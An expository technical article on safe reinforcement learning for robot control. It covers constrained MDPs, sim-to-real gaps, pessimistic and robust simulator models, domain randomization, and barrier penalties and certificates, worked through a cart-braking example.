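# Pessimistic models and barrier penalties in safe reinforcement learning for control

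## The control problem, the simulator and what counts as a violation

Reinforcement learning finds a control rule by trial and error. A training program lets the rule act on a system, scores the result, and adjusts the rule to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used this method to make four-legged robots cross rough ground and to fly racing quadrotors faster than human champions. Most machines have limits that must hold whatever the score, such as a joint's end stop or the distance a vehicle must keep from people and walls. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch that deals with these limits.

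Learning by trial and error is poorly suited to a limit that must hold from the first minute of operation. Engineers therefore usually train a control rule in a simulator, where collisions do no damage, and then install it on the real machine. Whether the limit still holds there depends on how the simulator differs from the machine, so engineers take two precautions. They make the simulator pessimistic, so that violations are at least as likely or as severe in it as in reality, and they heavily penalise violations, or close approaches to them, during training.

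### States, actions, rewards and costs

The state s is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The action a is whatever the controller can set, such as a brake force. The policy π is the learned rule that maps the state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. After each action the system moves to a new state according to its dynamics, written p(s′ | s, a), and the training program pays out a reward r. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 37% of its face value. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected discounted total,

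J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe reinforcement learning as a form of adaptive optimal control, except that a learned policy lacks the guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction that control theory can often provide.

A limit could go straight into the reward, as a deduction for crossing it. The engineer would then have to choose an exchange rate between, say, seconds saved and collisions caused. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps a separate account instead. It adds a cost c(s, a), for example 1 at every step on which the system is over the limit and 0 otherwise, with its own expected total

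C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, a method for moving policies safely from simulation to real robots, write the whole problem as a tuple (S, A, p, r, c, γ, ρ), where S and A are the sets of states and actions and ρ is the distribution of starting states. The task is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. A machine with several limits can have several costs, each with its own budget, as in the general form that Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give. A low rate of falls then cannot pay for a high rate of joint damage.

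Both J and C depend on the dynamics p, so the same policy can have a cost below d in the simulator and above d on the machine.

### Why training moves to a simulator

A method that learns about safety from observed costs has to observe some violations first. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) tested several such methods on an inverted pendulum, one of the simplest tasks in the field, with a state of just two numbers. The methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs, which is tolerable in simulation but would be ruinous for a walking robot.

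Training is also faster in a simulator. As and colleagues ran 200 million training steps in under an hour on a single consumer graphics card. A real robot that takes 50 control steps per second would have to run nonstop for 46 days to take as many. Simulated trials are repeatable too, so an engineer can compare two policies under identical conditions.

The main drawback of using a simulator is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to the same action in the same state. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to many causes. Friction and mass are hard to measure and drift over time. Real motors lag behind their commands, while in most simulators they respond immediately. Battery voltage sags under load, which reduces the available torque when the controller needs it most, and few simulators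 model batteries. Gears wear and components heat up. A more recent survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), separates errors in geometry and calibration, which careful modelling can often reduce, from errors in dynamics, such as actuator delay, backlash and contact, which current simulators capture only partly.

Aljalbout and colleagues also define a performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. For a critical limit, the signed difference in cost is more useful, because a simulator that overestimates the cost makes the policy slower or more conservative than necessary, while one that underestimates it can let the policy break the machine.

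Training selects policies for their simulated score, so any simulator error that understates the risk of a behaviour gives that behaviour an advantage. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well by relying on such errors. A simulator may be accurate over most of the state space but wrong in a thin region next to the limit, and a reward for speed or reach will often lead the policy into that region. Aljalbout and colleagues also hold that a simulator cannot match reality exactly and does not need to, since a policy can transfer if it tolerates the remaining differences.

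### A cart that must brake before a wall

As a simple example, a cart rolls towards a wall at 4 m/s. Its brakes nominally slow it at 5 m/s², but the true figure can be anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s², depending on wear and load. The state consists of the gap x between the cart and the wall and the speed v, and the state constraint is that the gap must never fall below zero. The reward favours finishing quickly, so the best policy brakes as late as possible.

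From speed v, brakes of strength b stop the cart in a distance v²/(2b) and a time v/b.

| True brake strength | Stopping distance from 4 m/s | Stopping time | Result if braking starts at a gap of 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 1.33 m | 0.67 s | stops 0.27 m short of the wall |
| 5 m/s² (nominal) | 1.6 m | 0.8 s | stops exactly at the wall |
| 4 m/s² | 2.0 m | 1.0 s | hits the wall at 1.8 m/s |

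Training in a simulator with nominal brakes produces a policy that starts to brake at 1.6 m. The policy never violates the limit in that simulator, so its simulated cost is zero. On a real cart with the weakest brakes, it hits the wall at nearly half its original speed. The crash results from a 20% error in one parameter, which can't be detected from the training record.

Brake strength is the only unknown here, which understates how far the simulator could be from reality. A lag of 0.1 seconds between the command and the brake force would add another 0.4 m to the stopping distance at this speed, as much as the drop from nominal to weakest brakes adds.

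At a gap of 1.6 m, the weak-braked cart has not touched anything, but no action can prevent the collision that comes 0.55 seconds later. LaValle (2020) calls the set of all such states the region of inevitable collision in *The region of inevitable collision*, and illustrates it with a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. The region grows with the square of the speed, because stopping distance does. The robotics paper *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* extends the idea to moving obstacles.

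Reinforcement learning uses different terms for the same idea. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state "irrecoverable" if it is not itself a violation but leads to one under every sequence of actions. Luo and Ma call a state "viable" if some policy can stay safe from there forever. The definition has to be stricter when the dynamics are random. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) count a state as potentially unsafe if every available action leaves some chance of ending up over the limit.

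Thomas and colleagues point out that an engineer can usually write down the forbidden states from the machine's specification, but would need the dynamics to write down the irrecoverable ones. For the cart, the irrecoverable states are those with x < v²/(2b), where b is uncertain. At 4 m/s with a gap of 1.8 m, a cart can still stop if it has nominal brakes, but not if it has the weakest ones, so we can't say whether that state is safe without choosing a model of the brakes. Most real machines have no such formula, and LaValle notes that no practical method exists for deciding accurately whether a given state is irrecoverable.

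Once a violation becomes unavoidable, it usually happens soon. Thomas and colleagues observe that a planner for a braking vehicle never has to look further ahead than the time the vehicle takes to stop. For this cart, that time is one second.

### Three ways to state the limit

"The cart must not hit the wall" sounds unambiguous, but it has at least three mathematical readings, and a policy can satisfy one while failing another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations in all. For a limit on the state, the choice comes down to these:

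- an expected cost budget, E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d, where c is 1 on every step over the limit;
- a bound on the probability of any violation in a run, P(the state is over the limit at some step) ≤ δ;
- a limit at every step, under which the probability of being over the limit is zero at each step of the run.

The CMDP itself limits only the expected amount of violation, which is the weakest standard. Suppose a robot arm has a budget of one step over its limit per run on average, ignoring discounting. If the arm stays within the limit in 95 of 100 runs and exceeds it for 20 steps in each of the other five, it averages one step per run and meets the budget exactly, despite five serious violations. A policy that exceeds the limit for one step in every run has the same average, so the budget doesn't distinguish a 5% chance of violation in each run from a certain one.

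Discounting loosens the budget further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 adds only 0.049 to the discounted cost, so a policy that exceeds the limit only at that step, but does so in every run, would satisfy a budget of 0.05.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, object to the CMDP because low cost at some times can offset a visit to the forbidden region at another. Xiong and colleagues raise the same objection and add that, in some formulations, a step well inside the limit earns a credit that cancels a step outside it.

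Wachi and colleagues connect these readings by proving that the probability of any violation in a run is never larger than the expected undiscounted number of steps in violation. If an engineer sets γ = 1 for the cost and a budget of 0.01, a policy that stays within the budget will have violations in at most 1% of runs. This bound is conservative, because a policy whose rare violations last many steps can exceed the budget even when far fewer than 1% of its runs contain a violation. The approach is popular because the probability of a violation is hard to optimise directly.

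For the cart, the expected number of crashes equals the probability of a crash, because the first crash ends the run. Suppose brake strength varies evenly between 4 and 6 m/s² from one run to the next. A policy that starts to brake at 1.8 m needs brakes of at least 4.44 m/s², so it crashes in 22% of runs, which is within a budget of 0.25. Braking from 1.96 m lowers the crash rate to 4%, and braking from 2.0 m lowers it to zero. If the strength instead varies between carts and stays fixed for each one, the same 22% is more serious, because about one cart in five crashes every time. The average over simulated carts is the same in both cases.

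The strictest reading adds only four centimetres to the starting distance here, because the weakest possible brakes happen to be only slightly weaker than the nearly weakest. If the brakes could fail completely, no starting distance would satisfy a limit at every step, and we would have to drop the requirement or leave the cart parked. A guarantee that a system will never violate a limit always depends on an assumed range of behaviour. Wachi and colleagues report that the stricter formulations usually reduce reward, and Gu and colleagues caution that a budget of zero can make a policy perform very poorly.

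For a wall or an end stop, the engineer plainly wants a limit at every step, but most available software does not optimise for one. The open-source libraries that Wachi and colleagues list mainly implement limits on cumulative cost, either in expectation or for every run. The two kinds of limit are partly connected, because a cumulative budget becomes a step-by-step condition if the controller tracks how much of the budget is left and never takes an action whose cost exceeds that amount. With a starting budget of zero, this condition requires that no step be in violation. In practice, though, many users keep the budget on expected cost and change what counts towards it.

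### Safety margins

A safety margin makes cost begin before the real limit is reached. As and colleagues used one on the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Their cost is 1 on any step where a joint is past 75% of its angle limit in either direction, and 0 otherwise. For a joint that can swing 60 degrees each way, cost begins at 45 degrees.

The constraint is on joint angle partly because the Go1's legs can collide with one another before any joint reaches its end stop, and such a collision can cause a fall or damage the hardware. The robot also measures joint angle accurately and directly, without a filter or an estimate. A limit on an estimated quantity would need a further margin for the estimation error.

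A margin changes what it means to satisfy the constraint. On the Go1, a policy is within its budget if its joints spend few steps in the outer quarter of their range. A joint may well enter that region on some steps, and may still be far from harm when it does. An expected budget that would be reckless for the end stop itself is therefore easier to defend for the soft limit. Lowering d, by contrast, makes the counted events rarer without moving the soft limit.

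A fixed safety margin for the cart is right at only one speed. At 4 m/s, the cart needs 0.4 m more to stop with the weakest brakes than with nominal ones. A policy that trains with nominal brakes and aims to stop 0.4 m short of the wall will start to brake at 2.0 m, which is enough even for the weakest brakes. But the difference between the two stopping distances is v²/40, which comes to 1.6 m at 8 m/s. A fixed margin is therefore either too small for a fast cart or larger than necessary for a slow one. Putting the weakest brakes into the simulator gives the right margin at every speed without anyone having to calculate it.

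### Two precautions, and two meanings of "barrier"

This is the argument for a pessimistic model, which is a model, or a set of models with an added cost, in which violations look at least as likely or severe as in reality. For the cart, it could be a single simulator with brakes of 4 m/s². It could also start from domain randomization, which trains one policy across many simulators with random physical parameters, provided the result gives more weight to the bad cases rather than just averaging over all the simulators.

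The other precaution is the violation penalty, which is subtracted from the reward or added to the cost when the system enters a forbidden state. Neither precaution does much alone. In the nominal simulator, the policy that brakes at 1.6 m never hits the wall, so it never incurs the penalty, and multiplying the penalty by a thousand changes nothing. In a pessimistic simulator, the cart hits the wall, but without a penalty the collision doesn't count against the policy in training.

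A barrier penalty partly avoids this dependence because it grows as the state nears the limit, rather than applying only on contact. A cart that stops exactly at the wall is therefore penalised even with nominal brakes. The idea comes from optimisation. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou, 2023) defines a barrier function in this classical sense as a smooth function of the distance to the limit that goes to infinity as the distance goes to zero, and gives 1/x and a logarithm as examples. A search that adds such a term to its objective stays strictly inside the permitted region, because the penalty grows without bound towards the edge.

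Control theorists use the word "barrier" differently. A barrier certificate is a function h used to prove that a system never leaves a safe set. In the discrete-time form that Luo and Ma use, h must be non-negative at the starting state and negative at every forbidden state, and whenever h is non-negative at one step, it must be non-negative at the next. So h stays non-negative throughout, and the system never reaches a forbidden state. Such a function does not have to go to infinity, and Almubarak and colleagues point out in their history of the two ideas that it usually does not. A control barrier function extends the certificate to systems whose actions can be chosen, by adding a condition that acceptable actions must meet. In a looser version, Wang and colleagues use a function whose expected value never rises during a run, and derive from it an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

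The confusion is common enough that Luo and Ma, whose method contains both objects, avoid calling the penalty-like one a barrier function. The cart example shows how much the two can differ. The penalty 1/x depends only on the gap, so at a given gap it is the same for a parked cart and a speeding one. A certificate for the weakest brakes is h = x − v²/8, the gap minus the distance those brakes need to stop the cart. Under full braking, h never decreases if the true braking strength is at least 4 m/s². At a gap of 1.8 m and a speed of 4 m/s, the penalty is only 0.56, a little over half its value at one metre. The certificate is −0.2, which means that a cart with the weakest brakes can no longer stop in time.

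## Choosing a pessimistic model of the real system

The certificate for the weakest brakes was easy to write because the cart has only one uncertain quantity, and weaker brakes are more dangerous at every speed. A single simulator with the weakest brakes is therefore pessimistic enough.

Few machines have a single worst-case model. If a second cart follows close behind the first, for example, strong brakes also become a danger, because the second cart may run into the first when it stops abruptly. The safest brake strength for the gap in front is then the most dangerous for the gap behind, so the engineer needs a set of models.

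To decide which quantities should vary in that set, the engineer can change one at a time in the simulator, keep the policy fixed, and measure how much closer the machine comes to its limit. For the cart at 4 m/s, a 20% loss of brake strength brings it 0.4 m closer, while a 1 cm error in the distance sensor brings it 1 cm closer. The model should be pessimistic about the quantities that have a large effect, since pessimism about the others makes training harder and adds little safety. The engineer must also decide how far each quantity varies and how the training program combines the results from different models. Published methods differ mainly in how they combine these results.

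### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard theory of planning with a set of models is the robust Markov decision process. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces the single transition probability p(s′ | s, a) with a set P(s, a) of candidate distributions for each state and action. The value of a policy is the lowest expected reward that any choice of candidates can produce, and the task is to find the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

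max over π of [ min over p in P of J_p(π) ],

where J_p(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under dynamics p. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, reached similar results independently. They describe the problem as a game in which the controller picks a policy and an opponent called "nature" picks the dynamics that hurt it most.

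Searching every combination of candidates would take far too long. Iyengar avoids this with an assumption called rectangularity, under which nature's choice at one state and time does not restrict its choices later. The planner can then find the worst case one step at a time:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of E(r + γV(s′)) ],

where V(s) is the best worst-case total from state s onwards. Ordinary planning uses the same equation without the minimum. For problems with finitely many states, Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the minimum costs little. Over a run of N steps, planning to accuracy ε takes longer by a factor of about log(N/ε). If the set is just a list of K candidates, the factor is K.

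Rectangularity makes the set more pessimistic than the engineer may have intended, because it lets the brake strength change at every step. This makes no difference in the wall example, where nature would choose 4 m/s² every time anyway. With a second cart behind, though, nature could switch between strong and weak brakes from one step to the next. No real cart does this, but the policy has to guard against it. Nilim and El Ghaoui would prefer a model in which nature fixes the dynamics once, which suits most machines better, but that version seems hard to solve. They instead let nature change the dynamics at every step, which errs on the safe side because the extra freedom can't make the worst case any milder.

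Data can determine how large the set should be. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a probability chosen in advance, and Nilim and El Ghaoui include every model that fits the observations nearly as well as the best one. Suppose the brakes slip on 10 of 100 test stops. The best estimate of the slip probability is 10%, but a 95% region of this kind reaches about 17%, so a robust policy must allow for 17%. If the brakes slip on 100 of 1,000 stops, the upper end falls to 12%. The guarantee holds only for models in the set.

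### A separate worst case for the limit

Iyengar's formula is pessimistic about reward. A critical limit needs pessimism about cost, and the robust constrained Markov decision process includes both:

maximise [ min over p in P of J_p(π) ] subject to [ max over p in P of C_p(π) ] ≤ d.

The minimum and the maximum can select different models. Suppose the cart must stop as close to the wall as possible, and it brakes fully from 2.0 m away. The weakest brakes stop it exactly at the wall, which gives the highest reward but leaves no safety margin. The strongest brakes stop it 0.67 m short, which gives the lowest reward but the largest margin.

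This conflict breaks the usual way of training with a constraint. Many CMDP algorithms train on r − λc as an ordinary reward, raising the multiplier λ while the policy is over its cost budget and lowering it otherwise. This works with one model, but no single reward signal can represent the robust problem because its reward and cost totals come from different models.

In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) construct an example with two states and two actions in which the multiplier version and the original problem have different optimal values. An algorithm that relies on a multiplier may therefore miss the best safe policy, although they note that the gap does not prove it will. Their algorithm uses no multiplier, but they tested it only on a grid world and on mountain car, a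 standard toy problem.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows another obstacle with a set of only two models. At some policies, the change that would improve the objective in one model cancels the change that would reduce the constraint cost in the other, so training stops at a suboptimal policy. The paper also proposed an algorithm with a guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy, but an erratum has withdrawn that guarantee. According to the erratum, the problem is NP-hard even with rectangularity, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. As and colleagues, who wrote before the erratum, credit the paper with the guarantee.

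An engineer can avoid much of this by being pessimistic only about the cost. A higher cost than expected means the cart hits the wall, while a lower reward means only that it is slow or stops too far away. SPiDR, by As and colleagues, averages the reward over its simulators and adds pessimism only to the cost.

### Why domain randomization is not pessimistic

Most robotics engineers use domain randomization instead of robust optimisation, because it barely changes an existing training program. If the random physical parameters ξ of each simulator, such as masses and friction coefficients, come from a distribution μ, the constrained problem that As and colleagues write down is

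maximise E[J_ξ(π)] subject to E[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d,

where both averages run over ξ drawn from μ.

A policy can meet a limit on average crashes across simulators even if it is dangerous in a few of them. With the earlier budget of 0.25 crashes per run, and simulated braking decelerations spread evenly between 4 and 6 m/s², the fastest permitted policy starts braking at 1.78 m and crashes a quarter of the carts. Adding simulators would not help, because it would only make the estimate of that 25% more precise.

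The range itself can also be wrong. If the engineer believes that brake strength lies between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², the policy that starts braking 1.78 m from the wall never crashes in any simulator within that range, so even a worst-case method would accept it. A real cart with brakes of 4 m/s² still hits the wall at 1.3 m/s.

As and colleagues give a three-state counterexample that isolates this problem. A run starts in s₀, moves after one step to either s₁ or s₂, and stays there forever. Each step in s₁ gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while s₂ gives neither. The policy's only choice that matters is between actions a₁ and a₂ in s₀. In every simulator, a₁ leads to s₁ with probability ½ + ε, and a₂ does so with probability ½. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε.

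With γ = 0.9, a run that reaches s₁ collects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9. With ε = 0.05, the expected costs are:

| Action in s₀ | Chance of s₁ in simulation | Simulated cost | Chance of s₁ in reality | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.55 | 4.95 | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| a₂ | 0.50 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 4.95 |

The budget is 4.95. Reward equals cost in this example, so training favors a₁, which has a higher reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation. In the real system, a₁ has a cost of 5.4, which violates the constraint, and only a₂ is safe.

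As and colleagues use the example to show how domain randomization fails. It fails here because the real system lies just outside the set of simulators. An error of five percentage points in one transition probability adds 0.45 to the cost, because its effect lasts for the rest of the run. Averaging plays no part in the failure, since all the simulators are identical and the average cost equals the worst cost. A robust method with the same simulators would also choose a₁. The engineer could prevent the violation by widening the set to include the real probabilities, or by lowering the simulated budget to 4.5, which would force the policy to choose a₂.

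Widening the set also has drawbacks. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, observe that aggressive randomization can make training unstable and that worst-case methods can produce overly conservative policies.

### Giving more weight to the bad models

A risk measure is a compromise between the average and the worst case. A common choice is conditional value at risk, which averages the cost over only the worst fraction α of the models. It equals the average over all models when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero.

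With α = 0.1 for the cart, braking deceleration spread evenly between 4 and 6 m/s², and the same budget of 0.25, at most a quarter of the worst tenth of carts may crash, which is 2.5% of all carts. The policy has to start braking at 1.975 m instead of 1.78 m. If no cart were allowed to crash, it would have to start only slightly earlier, at 2.0 m.

Conditional value at risk is one of the coherent risk measures, each of which equals the worst-case average over some set of reweightings of the models. For α = 0.1, a reweighting can make any model up to ten times as likely as the engineer assumed, but it can't give probability to a model that had none. A risk measure therefore doesn't account for a cart whose brakes are weaker than any in the simulator.

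Queeney and Benosman's RAMU ("risk-averse model uncertainty") builds coherent risk measures into temporal-difference learning, which estimates long-run reward and cost by repeatedly correcting the estimate at one state using the estimate at the next. The risk measure replaces the plain average over models in that correction, so the program does not have to train an opponent or solve a separate worst-case problem. The engineer still has to choose the distribution of models and the level of risk aversion. According to As and colleagues, RAMU performs strongly on simulated benchmarks but lacks a formal safety guarantee and works only with temporal-difference methods. It also did much worse on a real quadruped than in those benchmarks.

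### Requiring safety in every sampled model

Another option is to draw a limited number of models, as domain randomization does, but to apply the budget to each one separately. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach. They draw M possible dynamics functions f¹, …, f^M and require the policy to satisfy

C(π, fᵐ) ≤ d, with some margin, for every m from 1 to M.

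A low cost in one model can't compensate for a high cost in another. The argument for safety is that, with enough samples, at least one sampled model is probably close to the real system. A policy that is safe in all the models is safe in that one, and the margin covers the remaining difference between that model and the real system.

The number of samples needed is easy to work out for the cart. If the real brakes decelerate it at 4 m/s² and the samples are drawn uniformly between 4 and 6, each sample has a 5% chance of falling between 4 and 4.1. The chance that 59 samples all miss this interval is just under 5%. If the weakest sample is 4.1 m/s², the policy will brake 1.95 m from the wall and hit it at 0.6 m/s, so the cart needs another 5 cm of margin.

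Real dynamics are functions of the state and action, and a single number rarely describes them. Vignola and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error bar at every state and action, and from which a program can sample whole functions. To be at least 1 − δ sure that one sample is within ζ of the truth everywhere, they need

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

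where n is the number of state variables and B limits how far the real dynamics can differ from the engineer's initial model. The function φ(ζ) grows as the required closeness ζ shrinks.

The number of state variables appears inside an exponential in the sample bound, so the bound grows very quickly. With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ(ζ) = 2, chosen for illustration, it is about 440 samples for a system with two state variables and about 32 trillion for one with 12. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples produce safe policies in practice. An engineer who uses a practical number of samples is therefore relying more on those experiments than on the bound. Vignola and colleagues also offer a version that uses an ensemble of neural networks and can handle larger problems.

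The theory also makes demanding assumptions. The engineer must know B, which can represent the sim-to-real gap if the initial model is a simulator, and at least one policy must be safe by some margin in every model that B initially allows. Under these assumptions, the method keeps the expected cost within budget with high probability, even while it gathers data on the real system to improve its models. Because the guarantee covers only expected cost, occasional violations are still possible unless the budget rules them out.

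### Disturbing the actions during training

All these methods need a description of the possible models. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that this description is unavailable during training. They instead disturb the policy's actions, reasoning that a change in friction or mass affects a machine much as an unwanted change in its commands would.

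In one version, the simulator mixes random noise into each action. In another, it mixes in the action of an adversary, a second policy that learns to maximise the cost:

executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × adversary's action.

α sets the strength of the disturbance. With α = 0.2, if the cart's policy commands full nominal braking of 5 m/s² and the adversary commands none, the cart brakes at 4 m/s². This matches the weakest brakes, although the adversary has no information about brake wear. A third version uses no disturbance and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

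Zubia and colleagues first train a "guide" policy this way, with no task to perform. Doing nothing is safe in many environments but teaches the guide little, so they add a bonus for moving around. They then place the guide in a new environment with different dynamics, where it supervises a "student" that learns the real task. The student acts until the run incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. In simulation, guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs without losing overall performance, and some transferred with no violations.

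Zubia and colleagues also prove that if the set of possible target dynamics is bounded, there is some distance δ such that any policy that is safe for all dynamics within δ of the training environment is also safe in the target. The two environments must share the same actions, and a mapping between their states must preserve everything relevant to safety. The theorem does not give the size of δ or show whether any useful policy is safe for all dynamics within that distance. No general formula links α to δ, so they compare several values of α by experiment. The method takes little computation and needs little knowledge of the real system, but because it uses so little knowledge, an engineer cannot tell in advance which differences a given α will cover.

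### Dynamics that the simulator leaves out

A wider range only helps with quantities that the simulator includes. Suppose the real brakes have the 0.1-second delay mentioned earlier, but the simulator omits it. The delay adds 0.4 m to the stopping distance at 4 m/s, so with the weakest brakes the cart needs 2.4 m to stop, and the policy that starts braking 2.0 m from the wall hits it.

Pessimism about brake strength can hide the omission for a while. The next table shows a policy that was trained with the weakest brakes and starts full braking at a gap of v²/8. The real cart has nominal brakes with the 0.1-second delay.

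| Speed | Policy starts braking at | Real cart needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 8.0 m | 7.2 m | stops 0.8 m short |
| 4 m/s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | stops exactly at the wall |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.6 m | hits the wall at 1.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 0.125 m | 0.2 m | hits the wall at 0.87 m/s |

The policy is safe at high speed but crashes at low speed because the margin gained by assuming weak brakes grows with the square of the speed, while the distance lost to the delay grows only in proportion to speed. No fixed brake strength above zero can account for the delay at every speed. Testing this policy only at 8 m/s would show a large margin and miss the crashes at low speed.

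Engineers often leave such dynamics out deliberately, because a smaller model is faster to train on. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) analyses how this affects safety in cascade systems, where some "inner" states affect the remaining "outer" states but not the other way round. For example, a quadrotor's tilt determines its sideways acceleration, but its position doesn't affect its tilt. Rabiei and colleagues train a policy on a reduced model in which the quadrotor takes on any commanded tilt instantly. On the full system, a conventional controller tries to follow those commands, and the real tilt lags behind.

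Their bound on the probability that the full system stays safe for a whole run is

P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here δ is the violation budget in the reduced model, and the last term is the price of the missing dynamics. The initial tracking error is e₀, and D limits the total amount by which the commands change during the run. At each step, a fraction α of the old tracking error remains and the latest change in command adds new error in proportion to β. L measures how strongly an error in the inner state alters the next outer state. (This α has nothing to do with the disturbance strength or the risk level above.)

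The proof adds up the differences between the two models. A tracking error of e at one step changes the distribution of the next outer state by at most Le. Errors decay by a factor of α per step, so each error's total effect is at most 1/(1 − α) times its initial effect. The sum bounds how much the probability of a safe run can differ between the models.

The last term depends strongly on the inner controller. With invented values of L = 0.05, e₀ = 0.1, β = 0.5 and D = 2, it is 0.11 if α = 0.5 and 0.55 if α = 0.9. Rabiei and colleagues suggest compensating with a smaller δ in training, but this works only if the last term is below the acceptable violation rate. If that rate is 5%, even δ = 0 cannot compensate for a term of 0.11, and the engineer needs a faster inner controller, smoother commands or a fuller simulator.

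They tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its goal lies on the edge of the permitted region, so overshooting sideways is a violation. They trained one policy on the reduced model with δ = 0.025, then ran it on the full model with many settings of the inner controller, using 100 starting conditions for each. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, with a natural frequency of at most 5 rad/s and a damping ratio of at most 0.6. The tracking error was also largest with these settings.

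The pattern agrees with the bound, but the experiment does not test the bound's size. With zero violations in 100 runs, the true rate at any one setting could still be nearly 3%, above the 2.5% tolerance used in training. The "full" system was also a simulation, and it differed from the reduced model only in the dynamics that Rabiei and colleagues had deliberately left out. Flying a real quadrotor would add wind, sensor noise and motor lag. Still, the analysis gives engineers something they can measure on a test stand before the learned policy flies, namely the tracking error.

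### Ending the run where data are lacking

An older idea is to distrust the model wherever no data support it. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) does this for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded data. It fits several dynamics models to the data and marks a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. During training, any unknown pair ends the run with a large penalty. The policy's value in this pessimistic process is approximately a lower bound on its value in the real system.

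If the cart's records contain only speeds up to 3 m/s, the models may disagree at 4 m/s, and the policy will learn to stay slower. The engineer doesn't have to list what might be wrong at higher speeds. The models could also learn a brake delay from the records if they receive enough recent history to represent it.

The method needs data from the real machine before training starts. It also needs the models to disagree where they are wrong, because the program marks nothing as unknown if they all make the same mistake. The bound applies to reward, so the method protects a critical limit only if crossing it reduces the reward enough. The policy receives no penalty for model disagreement until the disagreement exceeds the threshold, at which point the run ends.

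## Charging the policy for states where simulated models disagree

SPiDR (short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") adds a penalty to the cost at every step, in proportion to how much a group of simulators disagree about the next state, instead of using a threshold as MOReL does. The penalty uses up part of the cost budget, which limits how much of the policy's behaviour can have uncertain outcomes. The simulators come from domain randomization, so the engineer needs no recorded data from the real machine.

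### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

As and colleagues derive SPiDR from a bound on the real cost of any policy π:

C_real(π) ≤ E[C_ξ(π)] + γL/(1 − γ) × E[W_ξ(s, a)].

- C_real(π) is the expected discounted cost on the real system, and E[C_ξ(π)] is the same quantity averaged over the simulators.
- W_ξ(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the next state in simulator ξ and the next state in reality. It is the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If both models predict a single next state, it is just the distance between the two predictions.
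- L is the largest change in expected future cost per unit of change in the state.
- The last average runs over the simulators and over the states and actions that the policy visits in them, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. Dividing by 1 − γ turns this average into a total for the run.

Domain randomization keeps the first term within budget and ignores the second.

The second term comes from comparing runs that start in the simulator and switch to the real dynamics at different steps. Delaying the switch by one step changes only where that step lands. The landing point moves by W on average, which changes the expected future cost by at most L × W. Adding up these changes, from a run that switches at once to one that never switches, gives the bound.

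The bound is exact in the three-state counterexample to domain randomization. W is 0.05 in the first state, L is 10, and the error happens once, so the second term is 0.9 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.45, which equals the difference between the real and simulated costs of the unsafe action a₁.

The second term is a sum over steps, so the training program can move it into the cost:

penalised cost = c(s, a) + γL × W(s, a),

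where W(s, a) is now the largest error of any simulator at that state and action. The safety theorem follows almost immediately. The charge is at least as large as the error wherever the policy goes, so the penalised simulated cost of any policy is at least its real cost. If the first is within the budget d, so is the second. In the three-state example, the charge raises the cost of a₁ to 5.4 and that of the safe action a₂ to 4.95, so with a budget of 4.95 only a₂ is acceptable.

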